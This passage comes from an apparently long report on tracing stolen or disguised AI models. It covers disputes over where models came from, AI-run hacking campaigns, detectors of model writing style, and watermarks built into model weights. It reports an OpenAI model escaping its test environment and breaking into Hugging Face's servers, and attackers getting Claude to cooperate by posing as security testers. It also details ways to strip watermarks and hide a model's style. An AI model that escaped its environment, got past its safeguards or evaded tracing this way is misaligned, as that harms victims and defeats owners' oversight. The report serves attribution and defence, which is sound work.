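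The correlation of 0.927 is harder to judge without knowing how often unrelated models score as high. The paper has since disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The South China Morning Post's headline, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* (2025), suggests that the accusers had inside knowledge, but anyone could have made this comparison because both companies had published their weights. Huawei could probably settle the matter by showing its training records.

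The most recent accusation concerns Agentaus 1, which the Australian company Trellis Data promoted as entirely Australian. Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* notes that the company claimed a global ranking of 43 without identifying the benchmark. On 18 November 2026, *中国一开源，全球都自研*, an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported that Agentaus had matched DeepSeek V4 Flash in all three tests that AI commentators ran on a fingerprinting website. The company had not replied.

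Getting the same match three times mainly rules out a fluke, because if the website tends to confuse the two models, it will do so every time. A second, independent method would add much more. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so even a proven match would probably show only that Trellis had misdescribed its product.

### A false alarm: Solar Open

The South Korean start-up Upstage developed its Solar Open 100B model for a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko, the chief executive of another Korean start-up, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived the model from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters and found them 96.8 percent similar in places. These parameters are multipliers that keep the numbers passing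 between a model's layers at a manageable size.

Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that the company's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion.

LayerNorm multipliers can look alike in unrelated models because they usually start at 1 and many stay fairly close to it. Suppose that in each of two unrelated models they average 1 and typically differ from it by 18 percent. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how well two lists of numbers line up, would then be about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 97 percent.

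Ko apologised, admitting that the LayerNorm values alone could not support his conclusion and that he had not verified it (Newsspace, 2026). *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute was over by 6 January. Upstage could clear itself in a day because it had kept its records and was willing to show them. A government accused of running a stolen model might be unwilling to show its records even if it was innocent.

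### Models that give the wrong name

In the Reflection case, a user reported on Hugging Face that the service, "when pushed hard", identified itself as a model made by Anthropic. Such answers are unreliable evidence of a model's origin because models often give the wrong name, as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did when it identified itself as GPT-4.

A language model has no separate record of who made it, so when asked, it gives the answer its training has made most likely. Since late 2022, many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT have appeared on the web, and a new model trained on enough of them may learn to do the same. Training on another model's replies has a stronger effect, because those replies may include that model's name and how it describes itself. Developers usually correct this with further training or a line in the system prompt, but the old answer can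 come back when a user asks in an unusual way or in another language.

Reflection's developers had trained it on synthetic data. If Claude wrote some of that data, the model could have named Anthropic without forwarding any requests. Chaudhary's concession that some of the behaviour was reproducible would fit either this explanation or forwarding, so the name is little help in telling them apart.

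A model that names its supposed maker without hesitation may still be a copy, since anyone running a stolen model can tell it in one sentence to use another name. The shared mistakes on the bamboo slips were much better evidence than the name a model gives, because someone who copies a model is unlikely to know about all its characteristic errors.

### How long recognition took

In August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, under the label "stealth model". It could handle about a million tokens at once, and developers could use it free for a week, almost without limit. The public was trying to identify it, but about a week after its release developers still did not know who had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access*. Nobody accused its maker of wrongdoing, and ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba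 had all launched models that year without at first claiming them.

| Model | Kind of case | Main clue | From release to first public claim about its origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu, January 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | Prompt format, identical phrasing | About 2 days | Mistral confirmed it after about 3 days |
| Llama3-V, May 2024 | Copy without credit | Same files, unpublished characters | 4 days | Two of its makers apologised after 5 or 6 days |
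| Reflection 70B, September 2024 | Unproven charge of forwarding requests | Replies that named Anthropic | About 3 days | Glaive's founder denied it |
| Pangu Pro, June 2025 | Unproven charge of derivation | Correlated weights, copyright notice | 4 days | Huawei denied it after 5 days |
| Solar Open, January 2026 | Mistaken charge | Similar LayerNorm values | Unclear | Upstage showed its records a day after the charge, and the accuser apologised |
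| Composer 2, March 2026 | Permitted reuse | References to Kimi | Hours | Cursor confirmed it by 21 March |
| Ox Alpha, August 2026 | Unnamed by choice | None that settled it | Speculation only | Maker unknown after about a week |
| Agentaus 1, November 2026 | Unproven charge of relabelling | Match on a fingerprinting website | Possibly the same day | No reply from the company |

People made specific claims about the origin of seven of these models. The companies or people involved confirmed three of the claims, the accuser withdrew one, and three remain open, so between three and six of the seven were correct. Settling these claims took private information in every case. Mistral knew what it had given its customers, ModelBest had its unpublished characters, and Upstage had its training logs.

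The lags are short largely because such a table can include only products like these, which thousands of strangers could use and were free to write about. If, purely for illustration, one user in 250,000 notices and reports a telling clue on any given day, a product with a million daily users would be exposed after about six hours on average. A model used by 200 analysts inside an intelligence agency would last 1,250 days on average, or more than three years. That assumes the analysts were as free to talk as Cursor's customers, when in reality they would be breaking the law.

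Several of the developers also drew scrutiny by claiming to have matched the best commercial models for under $500, to have the top open-source model in the world, or to have built everything in Australia. A thief would not need to make such claims. People who investigated could usually also find the supposed original, because its developer had published the weights or sold access to it. If a state stole a model that its owner had never released, the public, like Ox Alpha's users, would have no original to compare it with.

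The table also leaves out every disguised model that the public has not recognised. If a company quietly rebranded another's model in 2024 and has never drawn suspicion, the lag is already more than two years. The typical lag among all disguised models is therefore longer than among the recognised ones, but the size of the difference cannot be estimated from these cases.

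## What do AI-run cyber operations reveal about the model behind them?

The people who traced miqu and Llama3-V to their origins could download the models and test them. The victim of a hacking operation usually has only its logs, some code the attacker left behind and perhaps a list of missing files. This evidence often shows that the attacker used an AI model but rarely shows which one. When investigators have identified the model, they have learned it from the model's provider or from the attacker's own computers.

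### What an intrusion leaves behind

In the second half of 2026 many hackers began using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that give a language model a target and a set of hacking tools and let it work with little supervision. The best known is Artex, which a Chinese engineer published in July.

The most obvious sign of such a tool is speed. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Speed alone doesn't prove that an attacker used a language model, because ordinary scripts have long sent many requests a second. Fast improvisation is better evidence, such as an attacker changing approach within seconds of meeting an obstacle that no script's author could have foreseen.

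Another sign is the number of simultaneous targets. The security company CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Each victim sees only one intrusion, so only a security company or agency that can compare many victims can see the pattern.

Frameworks also leave traces in code and network traffic. Google's threat analysts say attackers are trading stealth for speed, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes them on the "recognizable identifiers" this leaves. These traces identify the framework but not the model, because Artex has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi.

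Language models also make characteristic mistakes, such as claiming success when they have failed and inventing details. After the developers of the web programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs for those flaws appeared online and did not work, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A victim might also find login attempts with passwords that never existed. But these mistakes are common to all current language models, so they only show that some model was involved.

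Only new vulnerabilities provide much evidence of how capable the model was. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but a model or a person could have found any single zero-day, and the attacker may have bought it or kept it secret for years.

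### How investigators have identified the model

Google's analysts found an attacker's server open to the internet, holding a framework called exploit_agent. The framework compared software before and after security updates to work out what had changed, then attacked sites that had not updated. The server was connected to several frontier models and several that ran locally. The FBI learned which models Artex users preferred in much the same way. On the Artex installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which raised no visible objections when the user described the work as security testing. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet.

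Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon decoy computers posing as AI model services received requests from Artex agents, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. The requests contained the agents' records of their own campaigns. In the largest campaign, the agents stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

These methods would work less well against someone running stolen weights. Amazon's decoys would receive nothing, because the thief would not need anyone else's service. A carelessly exposed server could still reveal the thief. Its settings would point to an unfamiliar local model, and if investigators could lawfully query that model, the weights' owner could run the same tests on it as on a suspect product.

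Decoys might also give an owner crude query access. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects these agents to stumble into honeypots, fake systems that defenders set up to attract intruders, because the agents favour speed over stealth (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)). An owner could hide one of its secret prompts in a file on a honeypot. If the planted response were a harmless action, such as opening a particular page on the decoy, the owner would see a copy of its model do this. An agent using the model through the owner's service would do the same, so the owner would also have to check its own logs to rule that out. Nobody appears to have reported trying this test, and an attacker who expected it could filter what the agent reads.

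### The campaign that Anthropic found in its logs

The most detailed public account of an AI-run operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which describes how attackers used the company's own Claude Code in a campaign it detected in mid-September. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and considers them Chinese and state-sponsored. It spent ten days mapping their activity, banning accounts and notifying victims. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* puts the number at up to four.

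People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one sequence the company describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, the campaign made thousands of requests, several a second. Claude also slowed the attackers down by mistakenly reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

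Almost all of this came from what Anthropic could see of the operation. The company based its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on the pace and volume of requests. A victim could have measured how quickly requests reached its own systems, but not how long a person spent approving them. It would also have found few unusual tools, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security software. In a later analysis of misuse cases, Anthropic gave this campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out for how an AI agent strung the techniques together, and MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, has no entries for that. An investigator who sorted the evidence by technique could easily have classified the campaign as an ordinary intrusion.

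Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude through its own service. If GTG-1002 had run a stolen copy on its own chips, Anthropic would have had no logged prompts to read and no accounts to ban. The group also wouldn't have had to pose as a security-testing firm to get Claude to cooperate. The remaining evidence would have been bursts of suspicious traffic at about 30 organisations and the loss of data at up to four of them, and perhaps nobody would have connected the attacks.

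The evidence that China backed the hackers is weaker than the evidence that they used Claude. According to Mint, Anthropic based the attribution on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. Fox Business reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked how the company had identified the group as Chinese-backed. The full report does not give the evidence for this. A provider can tell from its logs with near certainty which model an attacker used, but who the attacker was may remain in doubt.

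### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were probably behind several recent breaches of US government systems. It relied on outside experts and on US officials, who said they had grown more confident that the hackers had links to China. India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* lists three targets: an intelligence-analysis platform that the CIA and other agencies use, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Agriculture Department. The intelligence-analysis platform is unclassified and deals with open sources, though some later accounts mention secret networks.

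Investigators did not know whether the hackers had reached sensitive information or only probed the networks. The CIA declined to comment, the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not respond, and no agency had publicly named a culprit. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that President Trump shrugged the matter off with "We spy on China, they spy on us", which is not a formal attribution.

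CISA says in its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no count and did not identify the agencies affected, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out. It also did not blame a country or name a model.

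The case for AI involvement is that officials and experts thought it unusual for so many break-ins to succeed in different places at once, and that investigators found the hackers had used Artex. According to Dnews, a Greek news site, the use of Artex was also an early clue that the hackers had links to China. That clue is fairly weak, because anyone could download Artex, and copies kept circulating after its developer took down the original on 8 October. A Chinese engineer wrote it and several China-linked groups use it, but the FBI attributes its use to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", including criminals who took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

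No public source identifies the model that the hackers connected to Artex in these breaches. Based on the FBI's findings on other attackers, the most likely candidate is a DeepSeek Flash model, whose weights are free to download. No official in these accounts has suggested that the hackers used stolen weights. The Financial Times report on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic came out at about the same time, and one Hindustan Times article mentions both stories but does not claim that they are connected.

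### The argument by elimination

Since a victim's evidence seldom identifies the model, an investigator who suspects stolen weights has to rule out the alternatives one at a time.

The first step is to check the providers' logs. The victim gives each provider the times of the intrusion, the systems attacked and fragments of the attacker's commands, and the provider searches its records for them. Searching by content is better than searching for suspicious customers, because the account used in the attack may belong to somebody innocent. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their allowance of AI services. In one, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials were revoked. Underground shops resell this kind of access for $0.10 to $25 per million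 tokens, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*.

If one provider searches its logs and finds nothing, that rules out only its own models. Artex users can switch between several models, and the developers of DeepSeek and Kimi are unlikely to search their logs at the request of an American agency. Even if every American provider searched thoroughly and found nothing, the attacker could have used a Chinese company's service or an open-weight model.

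The next question is therefore whether an open-weight model could have carried out the operation. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, the highest of which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The other is a range, a simulated network that the model must get through without help. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

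| Open-weight model | Short tasks: similar to | Lag | The Last Ones: similar to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded from its results for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On the range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The ranges also have no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might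 still fail against a well-protected agency.

Open-weight models are a stronger candidate than these results suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas attackers do, and Anthropic expects the software around a model to matter increasingly in separating capable attackers from the rest. Cost is not an obstacle either. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At one such run per target, attacking Vapor Panda's 140 targets with the DeepSeek model would have cost about $167. An attack on many targets at once is therefore not evidence that the attacker had free use of an expensive model.

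The security company Enclave tested a later DeepSeek model on its own benchmark. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reports that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable systems, for a total of $4.65, and correctly failed on the four systems without the flaws. In five of the 11 cases it found a route the testers had not planned. Enclave is a vendor reporting on its own test, so the perfect score deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the FBI's finding that attackers favour the Flash models.

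If open-weight models seem too weak for the operation, the investigator still has to consider the attacker's own models and skill. A state may have access to its companies' unreleased models. Remler notes that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services. Google has found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. People could also do much of the work. At AISI's estimate of 20 hours per network, 30 networks would take 600 hours, less than a month's work for four experts. The experts could not match an AI agent's pace inside any one network, but they might have better tools, including ones stolen from another state's hackers.

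An operation that passes all these steps may still have an explanation other than theft. In July 2026, according to SlashGear, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test escaped its closed environment and used previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face's servers. The model was new, and no outsider had stolen it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An investigator with only the visible effects as evidence and no help from OpenAI could have mistaken the attack for the work of someone using stolen weights.

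The argument fails at an early step for the breaches of US agencies, because no provider has said publicly whether it searched its logs, and open-weight models could probably have done what the public accounts describe. CISA says that frameworks like Artex change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques or the vulnerabilities exploited. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are still mostly targeting known, unpatched flaws.

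### How the argument weakens as public models catch up

The GTG-1002 campaign shows how quickly such an inference can go out of date. The attackers used a version of Claude available by mid-September 2025, when open-weight models trailed by six to ten months. An investigator who found a similar operation then, with no matching traffic in any provider's logs, would have had some reason to suspect a stolen copy. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 performed as well on AISI's range as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the campaign ended. By then anyone could have downloaded a model that was probably good enough to repeat the campaign.

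The same decay can be put in numbers. Suppose that an operation needs the ability of a particular closed model, and let p be the probability that some open-weight model has caught up with it. An attacker with stolen weights and an attacker with an equally good open-weight model are equally likely to carry out the operation. An attacker with neither, who depends on its own models and skill, is only r times as likely to do so. If the providers' logs contain nothing, the likelihood ratio for theft is:

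likelihood ratio = 1 / (p + r × (1 − p))

The table uses an invented r of 0.05, prior odds of theft of 1 to 20, and the simple assumption that p rises evenly between four and seven months. Those are AISI's figures, used here as the earliest and latest dates for catching up, although they come from different kinds of test.

| Months since the closed model's release | p | Likelihood ratio | Odds of theft |
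|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2.7 | 1 to 7 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 to 14 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 to 20 |

Most of the loss comes in the first month in which an open-weight model might have caught up, because even a one-in-three chance that the capability has an innocent source outweighs all the unlikely innocent sources. With the longer lag of 2025, the same decline would have begun after six months and ended after ten. These months are counted from the model's release, so if a thief took the model three months before then, its abilities would stand out for three months longer.

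The result depends heavily on r. For a small criminal gang, 0.05 may be too high. For a state with skilled hackers and several strong AI companies, r might be 0.5, which makes the likelihood ratio only 2 even in the first four months. The argument is therefore strongest against attackers who have few other ways to get such abilities, but those attackers are also the least able to steal a frontier model. Their prior odds of theft should be well below 1 to 20, unless they could have bought a copy from a state or an insider.

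AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the latest advances on the usual schedule. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured. At the usual lag, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. That summer, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was the best open-weight model for offensive cyber work but could not complete the hardest stages of turning a flaw into a working attack, and that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on the test.

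While that gap lasts, an attacker who repeatedly turned difficult new flaws into working attacks at machine speed, and left no trace in any provider's logs, would give more reason to suspect stolen weights than any Artex intrusion made public so far.

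## Can propaganda or other text be traced to a stolen model?

An analyst studying a propaganda campaign usually has only the posts, so she can't use fingerprints that depend on questioning the model. She can still check whether the prose resembles a known model's. If the model's owner put a watermark in the weights before the theft, the owner can also look for it in the posts. Both methods can link a text to a model, sometimes very reliably, but linking it to a stolen copy is harder because many people use the same models lawfully.

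### Recognising a model by its prose

Model families have habits of wording that persist across subjects. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a system called ATLAS to recognise them. It adapts a separate version of a small open-weight model to the writing of each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Given a new text, ATLAS calculates how probable each token is under each version and picks the family whose version predicts the tokens best. It limits how much any one token can count, so an odd word cannot decide the result.

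The texts were only 90 to 220 words long, and a guess would be right one time in five.

| Test texts | ATLAS (percent correct) | Best rival method (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Same models and subjects as in training | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| New subjects | 98.0 | 95.3 |
| Newer versions of the models | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| New subjects and newer versions | 74.3 | 65.3 |

ATLAS was trained on the oldest of four versions in each model family, and its score fell 15 points on the three later ones. A thief who kept training a stolen copy would change it much as a developer does between releases, so a similar drop seems likely.

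General-purpose models can now do this without a list to choose from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked five models who had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and for 35 percent of the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol was right for only 59 percent of the texts from those three companies. The models explained their answers by pointing out that Claude puts spaces around its dashes, that GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, and that Gemini gives invented people common names.

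They were far worse at identifying the exact model. Fable 5.2 got it right for 64 percent of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its answer was usually an older model from the same company. Propaganda written by a stolen, unreleased model would therefore probably look like the work of one of its owner's public models, which anybody might have used. The owner could train a detector on samples from the unreleased model, but telling that model from the owner's released models is harder than telling Claude from GPT.

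Distillation makes it even harder to trace text to a stolen model. Fable 5.2 and the two other strongest detectors each attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and at least 89 percent of those by Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Even if they attributed every text by a stolen copy of Claude to Claude, that result would be at most about 1.1 times (1 / 0.89) as probable for a text from the stolen copy as for one from K3. Moonshot's style also changed quickly, since Fable 5.2 had recognised 77 percent of the texts by K2.6, the release before K3, as Moonshot's.

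A short list of suspects can also create a match. When Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to K2.6, it could choose GPT, Claude, Gemini or none of them. It hardly ever chose none, and it assigned 85 percent of the texts to Claude. Fable 5.2 could name any developer and usually named Moonshot. ATLAS does better when a model really was distilled from one of the three. In all six known cases it identified the right teacher, assigning between 63 and 94 percent of each model's texts to that teacher.

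A propagandist can easily hide a model's style by translating or rewriting its text. Influence operations often publish in several languages, and *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) reports that current methods generalise poorly between dissimilar language families and scripts. Rewriting probably hides the style better than translation, because most of the words then come from the second model. Desai and colleagues' results support this. When a model had drafted, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as a machine's 81 percent of the time, so the rewriter's habits usually showed. A thief could run each post through a small open-weight model, and the text would then mostly show that model's habits.

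### Why a watermark in the serving software disappears

A language model's weights determine only the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Separate software then picks one, usually using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will replace this random number with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers won't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage follow it. Anthropic adopted the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024, to comply with European Union rules on marking AI-generated content. The watermark is faint in short passages, factual statements and code, which leave the model little choice of words, and a complete rewrite removes it.

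The weights don't contain the watermark key. A thief who copies them has to supply its own software for picking tokens, and that software will use ordinary random numbers. The stolen copy therefore never produces the watermark, whether or not the thief knows it exists.

Prose that reads like Claude's but has no watermark is, for now, weak evidence of a stolen model. Anthropic said in August that it would take months to extend the watermark to its older models, and Kimi K3, a different model, also writes like Claude. A person who thoroughly rewrote Claude's draft would produce such a text too.

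### A watermark that travels with the weights

To mark the output of a stolen copy, the owner has to put the watermark into the weights themselves. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) presents a way to do this for mixture-of-experts models, an increasingly common type. Each layer of these models has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In OLMoE, one of the eight models tested, each layer has 64 experts and uses eight for each token.

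They assume a strong thief, who has the complete marked weights, knows how the method works, and can retrain the model or distil it into another. The thief lacks two things: the owner's secret seed, a number that drives a random selection, and the clean copy of the model from before the marking. The owner sees nothing of the thief's operation except some text. The method has four steps:

1. The seed selects a quarter of the model's vocabulary as "green" tokens. It also selects three experts, one in each of three layers in the second half of the model. It draws them from the experts that the router uses moderately often, because rarely used ones see too little text to learn the habit and the busiest ones handle too wide a variety.
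2. The owner trains only those three experts, for 600 steps, to make green tokens somewhat more likely whenever the router uses one of them. At all other positions, the training pushes the model to behave as it did before. This changes at most 0.006 percent of the weights.
3. To check a suspect text, the owner runs it through its own marked copy. The router's choice at each position depends only on the tokens so far, so the replay shows where the secret experts would have been active.
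4. At those positions, the owner counts how many of the next tokens are green and compares the count with what the clean model would have produced.

If g is the probability that the clean model gives to all green tokens together at a position, the expected count is the sum of g over the positions, and the score is:

score = (green tokens counted − green tokens expected) / √(sum of g × (1 − g))

Suppose a text has 300 tokens, a secret expert was active at 112 of them, and g is 0.25 each time. The clean model would produce an average of 28 green tokens at those 112 positions, with a standard deviation of √21, about 4.6. A text with 54 green tokens there is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, so it scores 5.7. The real g varies by position, but marked OLMoE text in the researchers' trials had a similar average score, 5.8.

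The owner then needs a threshold score above which text is flagged. In the OLMoE trials, a threshold set to flag 1 percent of the clean model's text would have flagged 4.7 percent of human writing. The researchers therefore scored four kinds of innocent text: text from the clean model, from people, from another model family, and from an innocently retrained relative of the clean model. They set the threshold high enough to flag no more than 1 percent of each kind.

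On new texts of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, the test detected an average of 92.5 percent of marked texts at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. The models lost 0.4 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks and 1.8 points on the coding benchmark. Their text became 14 percent less predictable to another model, a sign of some loss in quality. Older methods that mark the weights but affect every token lowered accuracy by three to six points in the same trials.

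te Lintelo and colleagues then attacked their own watermark in two of the models:

| What the thief does | Marked texts caught, OLMoE (percent) | Marked texts caught, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (percent) | Accuracy the thief loses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the copy unchanged | 95 | 92 | 0 |
| Stores the weights in 4 bits | 90 | 86 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Retrains the copy for 1,000 steps | 60 | 66 | Not reported |
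| Disables half of the experts that might carry the mark | 62 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Disables all of them | 1 | 1 | 5.3–6.0 |
| Distils the copy into a different model | 79 | 81 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Rewrites each text with another model | 35 | 57 | 0 |

The thief could not find the three experts by inspecting the weights. If it had ranked the candidates by how suspicious they looked, it would have had to disable more than 60 percent of them to remove all three. Always choosing the most probable token weakened the mark only a little, but it raised the false positive rate on innocent text to about 5 percent, so an owner who expects text generated this way needs a different threshold.

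Rewriting is the obvious choice for a propagandist because it leaves the stolen model intact, and the researchers did it with a model of only 7 billion weights. The test is also weak on short texts. It caught about half of the marked texts at 100 tokens and between a quarter and a third at 50, roughly the length of a short social media post. The owner can get more evidence by pooling many posts from the same suspect, provided that one model wrote them all.

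The method also depends on protecting the clean copy. A thief who steals that copy has an unmarked model, and one who steals both the clean and marked copies can compare them to find the altered experts. The method is therefore of little use if the owner stores the two copies together.

### What a watermark in the weights can prove

The owner's service runs on the marked weights too, so text its customers generate carries the same mark. Finding the mark in propaganda would show that the owner's model, or one trained on its output, probably wrote the text, but the propagandist might have used an account with the service rather than stolen weights.

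An owner could separate most of these cases by using both kinds of watermark. The serving software would mark everything customers receive, and the weights would mark everything the model writes, wherever it runs.

| Who wrote the text | Mark from the serving software | Mark from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's model, through its service | Yes | Yes |
| A stolen copy | No | Yes |
| A model distilled from the owner's replies | Probably not | Probably |
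| An unrelated model or a person | No | No |

A text with only the second mark could come from a thief or from a distiller, because a distilled model can learn that mark from its teacher's output. In te Lintelo and colleagues' trial, the student learned it from 40,000 passages of 512 tokens, about 20 million tokens in all, even though it had no experts of its own. Its teacher was the stolen copy, but replies bought through the service would show the same preference for green tokens. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 were much larger than the trial.

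The owner can avoid this problem by marking each version of the model with a different seed. As with other fingerprints, a match with an internal version would probably be due to theft or an insider. Anthropic's announcement describes only a mark in word choice, which would not help here.

### Screening a million accounts

Suppose 100 of a social media platform's million accounts post text from a stolen model. An investigator's test that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 innocent accounts will still flag about 100 of them. Even if the test also catches all 100 guilty accounts, about half of its flags will be wrong, because a likelihood ratio of 10,000 only offsets prior odds of about 1 to 10,000.

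| False-positive rate | Guilty accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92 or 93 | About 10,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 percent |

The first row uses the average results for the watermark in the weights and assumes that every account has posted enough text for a 300-token test. With those inputs, more than 99 percent of the flags would be wrong.

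Existing tests can hardly show that detectors achieve even the false-positive rate in the middle row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Desai and colleagues used to separate human from machine writing, flagged one of 9,687 human documents, or about 1 in 10,000. With only one error, the true rate could be nearly 6 in 10,000, which would mean almost 600 innocent accounts flagged per million. The model also flagged 0.5 percent of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that a commercial detector had judged human. Some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written, but if none were, the same rate would produce 5,000 false flags per million. Mass screening is now affordable, since GPT-6.1 Sol cost the researchers $27 per 1,000 documents, or $27,000 per million.

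Lawful users of the same model are a larger problem than statistical error. If 1 percent (an invented figure) of a million account holders wrote their posts with the owner's model through its service, even a perfect test for that model's style, or for a watermark in its weights, would correctly match 10,000 accounts that had nothing to do with the theft.

Investigators do better if they first find a suspicious network by other means, such as shared infrastructure or coordinated posting. If they start with odds of 1 to 20 that the network is using the owner's weights rather than an unrelated model, a positive watermark test raises those odds to more than 4 to 1. They would still have to rule out that the network generated its text through an ordinary account with the owner.

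### How investigators have identified the models behind influence operations

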